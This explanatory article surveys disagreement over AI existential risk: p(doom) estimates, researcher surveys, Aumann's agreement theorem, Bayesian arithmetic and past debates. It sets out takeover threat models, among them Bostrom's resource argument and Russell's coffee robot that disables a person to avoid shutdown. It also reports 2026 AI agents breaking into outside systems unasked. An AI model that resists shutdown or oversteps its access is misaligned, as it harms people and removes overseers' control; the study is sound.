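# Debate between researchers with opposed views on AI risk: what it has achieved and why it is rare

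## Who disagrees about AI risk, and how far apart are they?

Researchers, company heads and politicians disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. Some expect one unless the industry changes course, while others think the idea is too speculative to guide any decision. The answer affects what laboratories should build and what governments should allow, so many people have proposed that the opponents argue it out on stage, in writing or in a joint study. "Debate" here means debate between people, not the AI training method of the same name, in which models argue against each other.

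Most of the argument concerns existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world in which people survive but permanently lose all say over their future would count. People usually state their positions as credences, which are the probabilities they give to claims. People in the field half-jokingly call a credence in AI-caused catastrophe "p(doom)".

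### The main positions

AI safety researchers, as the term is used here, work on preventing catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI. Many of them fear extinction. The classic argument for that fear comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his book *Superintelligence*. He argues that a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at almost every mental task, would be very good at reaching its goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, material and computing power. People need those same resources to live, and their bodies are also made of usable matter. A system whose goals don't include human welfare could therefore wipe people out without any hostility. Other safety researchers worry about a slower process that Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, in which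 the economy, the state and other institutions come to need people less, and people gradually lose influence without any single AI system rebelling.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds the strongest form of this fear. Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, holds a more moderate version. The fear is also common inside AI companies. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Evan Hubinger leads a team that stress-tests alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 he put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

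Sceptics think existential risk from AI is very unlikely, too speculative to guide policy, or far off. Some doubt that AI will soon become capable enough to pose such a risk. Others expect very capable AI but think that people will keep control of it, as they have with earlier technologies, or that businesses and public bodies will adopt it slowly enough for everyone to adjust. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, is the best-known sceptic among AI's inventors. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that adoption will be slow and that people will stay in control.

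AI ethicists work on the harms of AI systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance, exploitation of labour and concentrated power. Prominent ethicists include Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, and the linguist Emily Bender. They object to talk of extinction mostly because it takes attention away from these harms. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the critics' argument that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws discussion, research and regulation away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. An ethicist can make this argument without estimating the probability of extinction, and it would keep some force even if that probability were not small. Ethicists and safety researchers have argued publicly about it for years.

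A fourth group wants faster development, either for the benefits or out of fear that a rival will get there first. The second motive dominates in Washington. After AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on outside organisations' computer systems, several industry leaders called for a slower pace, and the Trump administration refused. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump's reason: "whoever wins AI, wins". *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes a similar line from the Treasury, "We can't pause", because China would not. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the warning that AI could wipe out humanity nonsense, according to *Doomers vs boosters* (Euronews, 2026).

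### The spread in numbers

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects the estimates of well-known people, and they cover almost the whole range from zero to certainty.

| Person | Known as | Credence in AI-caused catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | Computer scientist, University of Louisville | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | over 95% |
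| Dan Hendrycks | Director, Center for AI Safety | over 80% |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder, the funder Open Philanthropy | 50% |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 46% |
| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla and SpaceX | 10–30% |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning pioneer | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning pioneer | 10–20% |
| Vitalik Buterin | Co-founder, the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform | 10% |
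| Yann LeCun | Deep learning pioneer | under 0.01% |

The highest estimate on this list is about ten thousand times the lowest. Some of that gap comes from loose wording, since "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe, and some comes from different assumptions about how governments and companies will respond. Sources also give different figures for the same person. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives 50% for Hinton, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10–20%. People also revise their views. In September 2026 Christiano said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

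Some critics think such numbers should carry no weight. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. She is right that nobody has measured the risk, since there are no past civilisations with advanced AI from which to count the failures. A credence of this kind shows only how strongly someone believes something, however precisely it is stated. It is still useful for comparing people's views. If one researcher says 50% and another says 0.01%, they disagree greatly, whereas two people who both call the risk "serious" may or may not agree.

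A list of famous names also overstates how polarised the field is, because people with extreme views are the most likely to become known for them. Surveys give a better picture of ordinary researchers. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, released in September 2026, presents the 2024 round. The blogger Scott Alexander, who himself thinks the danger is real, reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that over half of the respondents in that round put at least a 10% chance on AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that 72% wanted more priority for AI safety research.

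*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered a question with that wording in 2023, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which put the same question to 241 language models, notes that the human answers ranged from 0% to 100%. So the spread among rank-and-file researchers is as wide as among the famous ones, but most of their answers are near the low end.

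Researchers probably became only modestly more worried between the two rounds, even though the median has at least doubled if over half now say 10% or more. AI Impacts asked about extinction in several ways in 2023, and between 38% and 51% of respondents already gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. Because so many people choose 5% or 10%, a small increase in the share choosing 10% can double the median.

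Critics have objected to the framing of the AI Impacts questions, and it is a fair worry that asking people for the probability of extinction plants the idea. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two of four differently worded questions about outcomes of this kind, and that the medians were close, at 5% for most variants and 10% for one. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing, though the researchers may not have thought much about the matter before they were asked.

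In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw the two as roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Respondents named many different worries, most of them about the near term, and UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that the existential threat is not what concerns most researchers.

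The UCL and AI Impacts results are compatible, because a person can worry most about misinformation, think that AI will do more good than harm, and still put the chance of extinction at 10%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The UCL answers do show that extinction is not the first thing on most researchers' minds, which matters for anyone who wants to recruit them for a debate about it.

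All of these answers date from 2024 or earlier, before the agent break-ins of 2026, and there is little newer evidence. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This may be the AI Impacts survey under another description, so the figure should not count as independent evidence. The figure also measures support for a policy, which researchers can favour for reasons unrelated to extinction.

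### Overlapping camps

Many people hold more than one of the four positions. Amodei is the clearest example. His company builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world, yet he puts the chance of catastrophe at up to 25%, and in September 2026 he wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its best models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. Before OpenAI existed, Altman had published an essay making Bostrom's argument that a machine might wipe people out in pursuit of an unrelated goal. Some cynics say that company leaders invent the danger to advertise their products. Alexander answers that Amodei was discussing it in 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry.

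Concerns about ethics and safety also overlap among AI company employees. In July 2026, 1,171 people at the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Laura Weidinger, who has written on the social and ethical harms of language models. Weidinger's comment on the statement combines an ethicist's concern with a safety researcher's, warning against "a mindless race" without assurances that the technology will serve the public interest.

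Some people fit none of these groups. Buterin puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and wants to speed up technology, especially technology that helps people defend themselves. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, attacks the AI industry that the Trump administration protects. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, counts Bannon among the main voices and describes the dispute as a range of competing ideologies that don't divide simply into two sides. This makes choosing debaters awkward, because a debate has to put someone on each side and the organiser must decide which of several disagreements to stage.

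### What it would mean to resolve the disagreement

When people speak of resolving the dispute about AI risk, they may have any of three results in mind.

One test of whether a debate has made progress is whether the participants' estimates of the risk converge. Suppose a safety researcher begins at 40% and a sceptic at 1%, and after some months of discussion they are at 25% and 5%. An organiser can easily check this by asking for their estimates before and after. But convergence doesn't prove that they are closer to the truth. People also change their estimates out of politeness or respect for a famous opponent, and two people can agree on a wrong number. The test also misses disputes that were never about probability, including much of the one between ethicists and safety researchers.

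The two sides may also find out exactly where they differ. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. A safety researcher, for example, may expect catastrophe because she thinks AI systems will soon take over AI research and improve faster than anyone can supervise. If she learned that this would take forty years, her credence in catastrophe would drop sharply, so the speed of automation is a crux for her. A sceptic may believe that people can always switch off a dangerous system, so speed matters little to him. The two could argue about speed at length without either changing their credence. Once they notice this, they know what evidence each would need to see, though their credences may stay the same.

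Finally, opponents can agree on what to do even when they disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% may both want independent testing of powerful models before release, because either risk is large enough to justify the cost. An ethicist may want the same testing to catch discrimination. *Pacing the Frontier* gives no probability of catastrophe, so people with very different estimates could sign it. Such agreement can be shallow, though. The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development, and to decide whether to use them, they would have to say how large they think the danger is.

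## Should talking be expected to bring opponents closer?

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people who start from the same assumptions and reason correctly cannot knowingly hold different credences, even if they have seen different evidence. If the theorem applied to AI risk, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy would have to agree once each was sure of the other's honest credence. They don't agree, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail in their case. What a conversation could achieve depends on which assumption fails.

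### The agreement theorem

The theorem requires both people to be Bayesians. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a set of credences held before seeing any evidence, and revises it by the rules of probability on learning something new. The two people must also have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same credences if they had the same information. Their current credences must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann notes that two people reach common knowledge if they tell each other their credences and trust each other. Under these conditions, their credences must be equal.

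In his own illustration, two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other only these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. In a harder version, each makes several tosses and doesn't know how many the other made. Someone who saw three heads and one tail would also say 2/3, so the listener can no longer tell how much evidence is behind the number. The two then have to exchange revised numbers repeatedly, and the theorem implies that the numbers will eventually match.

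The proof uses an outsider who has the same prior as the two people and knows only what is common knowledge between them. If the first person's credence is commonly known to be 30%, it is 30% in every situation that fits the common knowledge, whatever private evidence led to it. The outsider averages over these situations and also arrives at 30%. If the second person's credence were commonly known to be 10%, the same reasoning would lead the outsider to 10%. The outsider can't hold both credences on the same information, so the two people's credences can't differ.

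Two people can rationally disagree about the probability of an event even when each knows the other's estimate. Aumann gives a small example in which one person's estimate is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and both know this. They can keep these estimates because one of them isn't sure that the other knows.

Reaching agreement can also take time. *Agreeing to disagree politically* cites a result that the exchange ends after a finite but possibly very large number of steps. Approximate agreement comes sooner. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that after two Bayesians have exchanged about a thousand bits, roughly the content of a long sentence, there is less than a 10% chance that they still differ by more than ten percentage points.

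### Is persistent disagreement a sign of dishonesty?

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) drew an uncomfortable conclusion from this theory. The people who shaped the AI risk debate have long known the paper's argument, and Cowen and Hanson thank both Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky in the acknowledgements.

Cowen and Hanson first show that most of the theorem's assumptions can be weakened. The two people needn't be certain that they have understood each other or that the other is honest. If each sees only a small chance of a lie or a misunderstanding, the difference between their estimates must also be small. They needn't be perfect reasoners either, as long as each has what Cowen and Hanson call a rational core, which treats the person's own hunches as data and tries to correct them for bias.

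A simple test can check whether people behave like this. Suppose Mary has just told John her estimate. If he makes full use of it, she can't predict whether his next estimate will be above or below hers, because anything that let her predict it would be information he had failed to use. In real disputes such predictions are easy. Anyone who follows the AI debate would readily bet that Yudkowsky's next estimate will be higher than LeCun's.

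Cowen and Hanson's explanation is that most people believe, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. People readily criticise such self-favouring beliefs in others. Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest when someone breaks the standards of reasoning that he applies to everyone else. He need not be lying, and usually he has deceived himself.

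The mathematical part of the argument is strong, but the further claim of dishonesty depends on a few surveys in which people assess themselves and on the authors' impression of what people complain about. The argument also doesn't show which side is biased. A commenter on *disagreement comes from the dark world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that even two truthful people will fail to converge if one of them wrongly believes that the other isn't seeking the truth.

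### How the assumptions fare in the AI case

Opponents have only partial common knowledge of each other's views. Many well-known people have published their probabilities of "doom", but they define the word differently, so two different numbers may not conflict. Trust is also limited, and a sceptic who thinks Dario Amodei's warnings are advertising will learn nothing from his estimate. Long conversations can probably solve both problems, since opponents can agree on a definition and may come to see that the other is sincere.

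Few researchers work out their credence in catastrophe by Bayesian calculation, and some may have no settled number until they answer a survey. The theory extends far enough to imperfect reasoners that this alone wouldn't excuse a lasting disagreement, but systematic bias might. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of bias, and he reported a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people disregard unpleasant information. This could affect both sides of the AI debate, since some researchers would find it unpleasant to think that their work may help to kill everyone, and others that they have spent a career on a danger that doesn't exist.

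The assumption that both sides share a common prior is the most doubtful. One person starts from the record of earlier technologies, which people have mostly kept under control, while another starts from what happened to other species once humans became much more intelligent than them. Neither starting point is a private observation that one person could just share with the other.

Whether rational people may have different priors is controversial. The economist John Harsanyi held that they may not, and that every difference in credence should come from a difference in information. Others treat a prior as something like a taste, which can't be wrong. Cowen and Hanson describe an intermediate position, based on where a person's prior came from. Suppose a safety researcher realises that she would have had the sceptic's prior if she had trained in a robotics laboratory and had never met Bostrom's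 readers. If she thinks chance determined which of them got which prior, she seems to have little reason to favour her own. This is a good argument for humility, but it doesn't determine what probability she should adopt.

### What shared evidence does to the gap

Opponents with different priors can still learn from the same evidence. How far this brings them together is a matter of arithmetic, and it is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A Bayesian updates by multiplying:

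new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Two opposed groups of forecasters who studied AI risk together put it at 20% and 0.12%. A worried researcher and a sceptic with those estimates have odds of 0.25 and about 0.0012, which differ by a factor of about 208. If both give an alarming test result a likelihood ratio of 10, the worried researcher moves to about 71% and the sceptic to about 1.2%. Both odds have risen tenfold, so they still differ by the same factor.

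Suppose instead that the sceptic gives the result a ratio of 50 and the worried researcher only 2. They move to about 5.7% and 33%, and the factor falls to about 8. Both readings can be reasonable. The sceptic may have expected such a system to misbehave perhaps 1% of the time if AI turns out safe and 50% of the time if it leads to catastrophe. The worried researcher may have expected 40% and 80%, so the result surprises the sceptic more and moves him more.

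So a single piece of evidence narrows the gap in odds only if the two sides read it differently, with the sceptic taking it as a stronger sign of danger than the worried researcher does. If the worried researcher sees the misbehaviour as a warning, while the sceptic sees it as proof that engineers find such faults in time, it drives them further apart.

Several pieces of evidence can bring the two researchers to the same answer even if they interpret each piece the same way. The table follows them through five results, each with a likelihood ratio of 10 for both.

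| Results so far | Worried researcher | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 1 | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| 2 | 96% | 11% | 85 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 55% | 45 |
| 4 | 99.96% | 92% | 8 |
| 5 | 99.996% | 99.2% | 1 |

The factor of 208 never changes, but after five results it no longer matters, because both researchers are nearly certain. Reassuring evidence works the same way. Two results that each divide the odds by 10 would take the worried researcher from 20% to about 0.25%, and the sceptic would be lower still. The results have to be independent, since ten articles about one experiment count as one piece of evidence. For AI risk, however, the strongest evidence of danger might arrive too late to be useful.

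The table also shows that comparing percentages can be misleading. After two results the researchers are 85 points apart, and an organiser who had asked for their estimates before and after would conclude that the exchange had polarised them. Even when the factor fell from 208 to 8, the gap grew from 20 to 28 percentage points.

A debate seldom produces new observations, but it can let each side treat the other's opinion as evidence, as in the coin example, or change how people read evidence they already have. If the sceptic explains why he expects safe systems to behave well, the worried researcher learns which results would surprise the sceptic, and the two of them can look for one.

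### When there is no common ground to argue from

All of this assumes that the two sides agree on what counts as evidence. Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, argued that some opponents do not agree even on that. He calls an argument normal when the people in it share many beliefs and preferences and agree on how to settle their dispute. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can check the record book. If one of them refused to trust record books at all, the other would have nothing to appeal to.

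Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between framework propositions, the background commitments on which ordinary arguments rest. In his example, abortion, the two sides can agree on when the heartbeat begins and on the sanctity of human life and still disagree about whether a fetus is a person. Stating the background commitments openly doesn't help much, because each belongs to a system of beliefs that support one another. He asks what rational procedure could resolve such a dispute and answers "NONE". People can then only try to convert each other, as missionaries do. He adds that deep disagreements needn't be common, and that a heated argument isn't necessarily a deep one.

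Philosophers soon objected. Lugg (1986) subtitled his reply, *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, "No Cause for Alarm". Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argued that deep disagreements do have rational resolutions, and that one candidate is for both sides to suspend judgement. *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, by Godden and a co-author, discusses cases in which reason did help to resolve a deep disagreement. The most useful point for AI risk comes from a 2005 paper co-written by Larry Wright, which separates the claim that argument can't settle a dispute from the much stronger claim that nothing rational can. Two researchers who fail to persuade each other for years may still both change their minds when an experiment comes out.

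The AI dispute is deep in one respect, which is how researchers weigh theoretical arguments. Some accept a long theoretical argument as a good reason to expect catastrophe, while others give such arguments almost no weight until somebody demonstrates the problem in a working system. No factual record settles which attitude is right. But unlike the abortion debate, this one includes many questions whose answers will eventually be known, such as how soon AI systems can do AI research without help, and people with opposite attitudes to theory can still bet on those.

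### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) gives some evidence on what kind of disagreement this is. The researchers analysed 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many prominent people in AI. They had three language models break each guest's case into a conclusion and the premises behind it. Each premise was a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a moral judgement. On existential risk they found 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic conclusions. Pairing every optimist's case with every pessimist's gave 1,118 pairs, and the models found a real disagreement in 1,072. For each of these, the models looked for the root, the earliest conflict that didn't depend on another.

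| Type of premise at the root | Share of disagreements | Share expected from how common such premises are |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 36.85% | 27.95% |
| Forecast | 26.68% | 15.11% |
| Present fact | 18.84% | 38.13% |
| Definition | 17.26% | 3.68% |
| Moral | 1.23% | 15.13% |

So the guests rarely disagreed about values. Truong and colleagues sorted the causal conflicts by theme and repeatedly found the same opposition. Optimists tend to see AI as something that engineers design and can therefore control, while pessimists see its behaviour as emerging from a training process that nobody fully understands. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, disagreed because LeCun assumed that design can control AI behaviour, while Yampolskiy assumed that controlling a superintelligence is impossible.

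The percentages are less reliable than they look. They add up to slightly more than 100, and the paper later sorts 518 causal conflicts, although 36.85% of the 1,072 pairs is only 395. The pairs are far from independent because they recombine the same 69 conclusions. The categories are also unclear, since the models classed the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy as one about present facts. The paper mentions earlier work in which language models, asked to diagnose conflicts, attributed too many of them to causal beliefs.

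The near absence of moral conflict is the finding that needs the most cautious interpretation. Guests left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, and the models filled them in with statements that nobody on the podcast was likely to deny, such as that the destruction of humanity is bad. The study also excluded pairs whose reasoning concerned different aspects of AI risk. This design would largely miss an ethicist who thinks that talk of extinction distracts from present injustice. The finding is therefore good evidence that worried and sceptical technologists share a goal, but only weak evidence about the disagreement between safety researchers and ethicists.

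This is fairly hopeful for debate between technologists, because research can inform causal questions in a way that it can't inform values. Truong and colleagues are more cautious. They think experiments can address some conflicts, such as what regulation would do, and can at least narrow the range of answers on whether safeguards will work. They call other conflicts "axiomatic", including whether the danger lies in human misuse or in advanced AI itself. That seems too pessimistic. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems although nobody had asked them to, which is evidence that harm doesn't require a malicious user.

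### Who has to prove what?

Opponents who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about who bears the burden of proof when that evidence is inconclusive. Safety researchers usually put it on those who build AI. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that in other high-risk industries the developer or manufacturer must show that the risk stays below an acceptable level. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) likewise holds that developers must prove their systems safe, and that safety researchers needn't prove them dangerous.

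*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) derives this from the consequences of being wrong. Wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk would be enormously harmful, so a fairly weak case is enough to justify taking the risk seriously, while the case for setting it aside has to be extremely strong. In a world of about eight billion people, even the sceptic's 0.12% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone amounts to almost ten million expected deaths.

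Sceptics reasonably answer that one can describe any number of catastrophes that nobody can rule out, so a rule that requires action against all of them is useless. Precautions can also do great harm, for example by delaying medical advances or letting a hostile state take the lead. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, an online essay which concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures, asks those who disagree which premise they reject. One commenter replied in January 2026, disputing both the probability and the inference from it to the conclusion.

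The argument from costs justifies spending money on a danger that one thinks unlikely, but it doesn't make the danger any more likely. A sceptic who fails to prove that AI is safe has no reason to raise his estimate of the risk. Debaters often confuse the question of how large the risk is with the question of what to do about it. Because neither side can prove its case in advance, each can leave a debate convinced that the other failed to meet the burden of proof. It helps if they settle beforehand which question they are arguing about.

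### Are these credences probabilities at all?

The agreement theorem and the arithmetic of odds both assume that a credence in catastrophe is a meaningful probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Center for Security and Emerging Technology), objects that a single number mixes up randomness and ignorance. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But the unseen sides might all be blank or all have stars, so the actual probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6.

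Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, which measures the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 Plausibility, which measures how much the evidence against that outcome leaves open. The gap between them is ignorance. He argues that nearly all the uncertainty about AI is ignorance, and that a single figure doesn't show this. Someone who says 25% may have strong evidence for that figure or almost none.

Lohn shows that two camps that put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and 25% could have the same Belief in it. Both assign 0.0005 to the evidence for catastrophe. The sceptics assign 0.4995 to the evidence against and 0.5 to ignorance, while the worried assign 0.0015 to the evidence against and 0.998 to ignorance. Lohn gets the probabilities of 0.1% and 25% by dividing the evidence for by the total evidence on both sides. If so, the two camps would waste their time arguing over the evidence for catastrophe,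 since they would differ only on the evidence against it and on how much anyone knows.

The example shows only what is possible, since nobody has yet asked the two camps for these figures. It also depends on how evidence is converted into probability. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, another common convention, turns the same figures into about 25% and 50%, and the huge disagreement mostly disappears. Lohn concedes that the rules for combining several experts' Beliefs can give varied and strange results, that Belief is as much a guess as probability is, and that forecasters have had far more practice with probabilities.

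Cowen and Hanson also recall, in a footnote, an old argument for sticking with probabilities. Anyone willing to bet on either side of any question must offer odds that obey the rules of probability, or a clever opponent can arrange a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. A cautious researcher can refuse to bet, or can give a range such as 1% to 30% instead of a single figure. This is often more honest, but two people whose ranges don't overlap still disagree, and Cowen and Hanson note that versions of the agreement theorem also cover people who reason this way.

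## What have public debates between opponents achieved?

Researchers with opposed views on AI risk have argued in public since at least 2008, on blogs, on Facebook, in published chat logs and on stage. There is little sign that any of them changed their minds as a result. Their audiences' views shifted somewhat more, although the organisers measured this poorly. The debates also recorded what each side expected, and enough time has passed to check some of those expectations.

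### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sudden takeoff

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from June to December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. They mainly debated takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They disagreed about whether one AI project could improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, an event that people in the debate called "foom". In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Dai and Crowley list the related subjects, including whole brain emulation (a detailed copy of a human brain running on a computer).

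Yudkowsky argued that because designing AI is a mental task, an AI that became good at it could improve its own program, and the improved program would be better at finding further improvements. He also argued from evolution that a modest change in design can produce an enormous change in power, since human brains are built much like those of other apes, yet only humans have reached the Moon. He concluded that a small team with the right insights might go from a harmless program to one that nobody could stop, perhaps within weeks.

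Hanson started from economic history. The world economy took roughly 250,000 years to double under hunting and gathering, 1,000 under farming, and 15 under industry. He accepted that AI might bring another such jump in growth. But farming and industry did not let one village or one factory take over the world, because innovators traded with neighbours, who copied them. Hanson also thought that intelligence depends more on a huge stock of separate pieces of knowledge than on a few deep insights, so no small team could assemble that knowledge alone.

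Much depends on who is right. If one project can leap ahead, its first very capable system has to be safe from the start, because nobody outside the project will be powerful enough to correct a mistake. If progress is spread over thousands of firms, most mistakes will be local, and laws and competitors can deal with them.

In June 2011 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated live at a private event at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky defended the claim that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would "quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than the pioneers of farming and industry did. Before the debate, 45 people sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards the count was 32 to 33, so Yudkowsky's share fell from 53% to 49%. Hanson reports the motion and the votes in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011).

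Hanson put his own "win" in quotation marks, remarking that contrarians usually win such votes. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *hanson debating yudkowsky jun 2011* gave another reason to doubt the result. Twenty people who voted the first time didn't vote the second time, and the margin between the two men changed by only six votes, so the whole swing could have come from who stopped voting.

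Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gave up his position, and Hanson published another post on the subject in 2014. Scott Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that he was one of thousands of people who followed the exchange in 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky later collected the posts, the transcript of their live debate and a summary by Kaj Sotala in a book of more than 700 pages. People who later took up the takeoff question could start from arguments that both sides had already worked out in detail.

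### LeCun and Russell on whether machines would seek power

In 2019 Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an article arguing that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In their view, that drive evolved in some social animals, and engineers have no reason to give it to machines. When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, several well-known researchers joined the discussion in the comments, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

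Russell answered that a machine needs no drive to dominate. He described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A person might switch it off, but the robot can disable that person first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the coffee is worth 1 point to the robot and there is a 1% chance that the person switches it off on the way. The robot's expected score is 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it disables them. A robot that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the person, without any malice or instinct for survival. Like Bostrom's point about resources, this is a case of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same means.

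Without disputing the mathematics, LeCun objected that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would give it such a goal without safeguards. In the example, a designer could subtract 10 points for harming a person, and the robot would then leave the person alone. If the machine misbehaved in a new way, engineers could add another term to its objective, much as lawmakers pass new laws.

The penalty works for a shortcut the designer has thought of. Russell worried more broadly that a very capable machine would find others, and that its makers might not get the chance to add a penalty for them afterwards. So the two men agreed about what a badly specified machine would do, but disagreed about whether competent engineers would build one and whether they could repair it in time. Truong and colleagues later found the same opposition between design and emergence among podcast guests.

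The thread made this difference clear but didn't resolve it. LeCun made nearly the same case four years later in Toronto. Bengio switched sides in between, for reasons unrelated to the thread.

### Yudkowsky's conversations with Ngo and Christiano

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky held a series of long text conversations with researchers who shared his concern about AI but were much more hopeful, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the logs. The conversations had no live audience and no vote, and the participants could spend hours on one point.

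Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, discussed with Eliezer Yudkowsky how hard it would be to make a powerful AI safe. Ngo thought that an AI might be very good at answering questions and proposing plans without wanting anything itself, so people could use it to solve the rest of the safety problem. Yudkowsky replied that the planning itself is dangerous, because a system that can find a plan for reaching a very difficult goal has to search for actions that overcome every obstacle, including human interference. Ngo asked what successful predictions this theory had made in advance. Yudkowsky compared the theory to the laws of physics that rule out perpetual motion, which let an engineer reject a proposed machine without finding out which part fails.

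They also returned to self-improvement. Yudkowsky said that an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, would clearly be enough to start a runaway process. He was less sure whether a weaker system would be enough, but said this didn't mean he knew the threshold was that high.

Paul Christiano took up a version of Hanson's position. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He argued that a slightly worse version precedes almost every impressive technology. If AI that can do all of a scientist's work would be worth trillions, AI that can do half of it would be worth a lot too, and investors would already have invested heavily in it. Yudkowsky thought some abilities have thresholds, as with a nuclear chain reaction, which fizzles out below a critical mass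 and explodes above it. He also expected regulation and slow-moving industries to keep AI from transforming the economy before it became dangerous.

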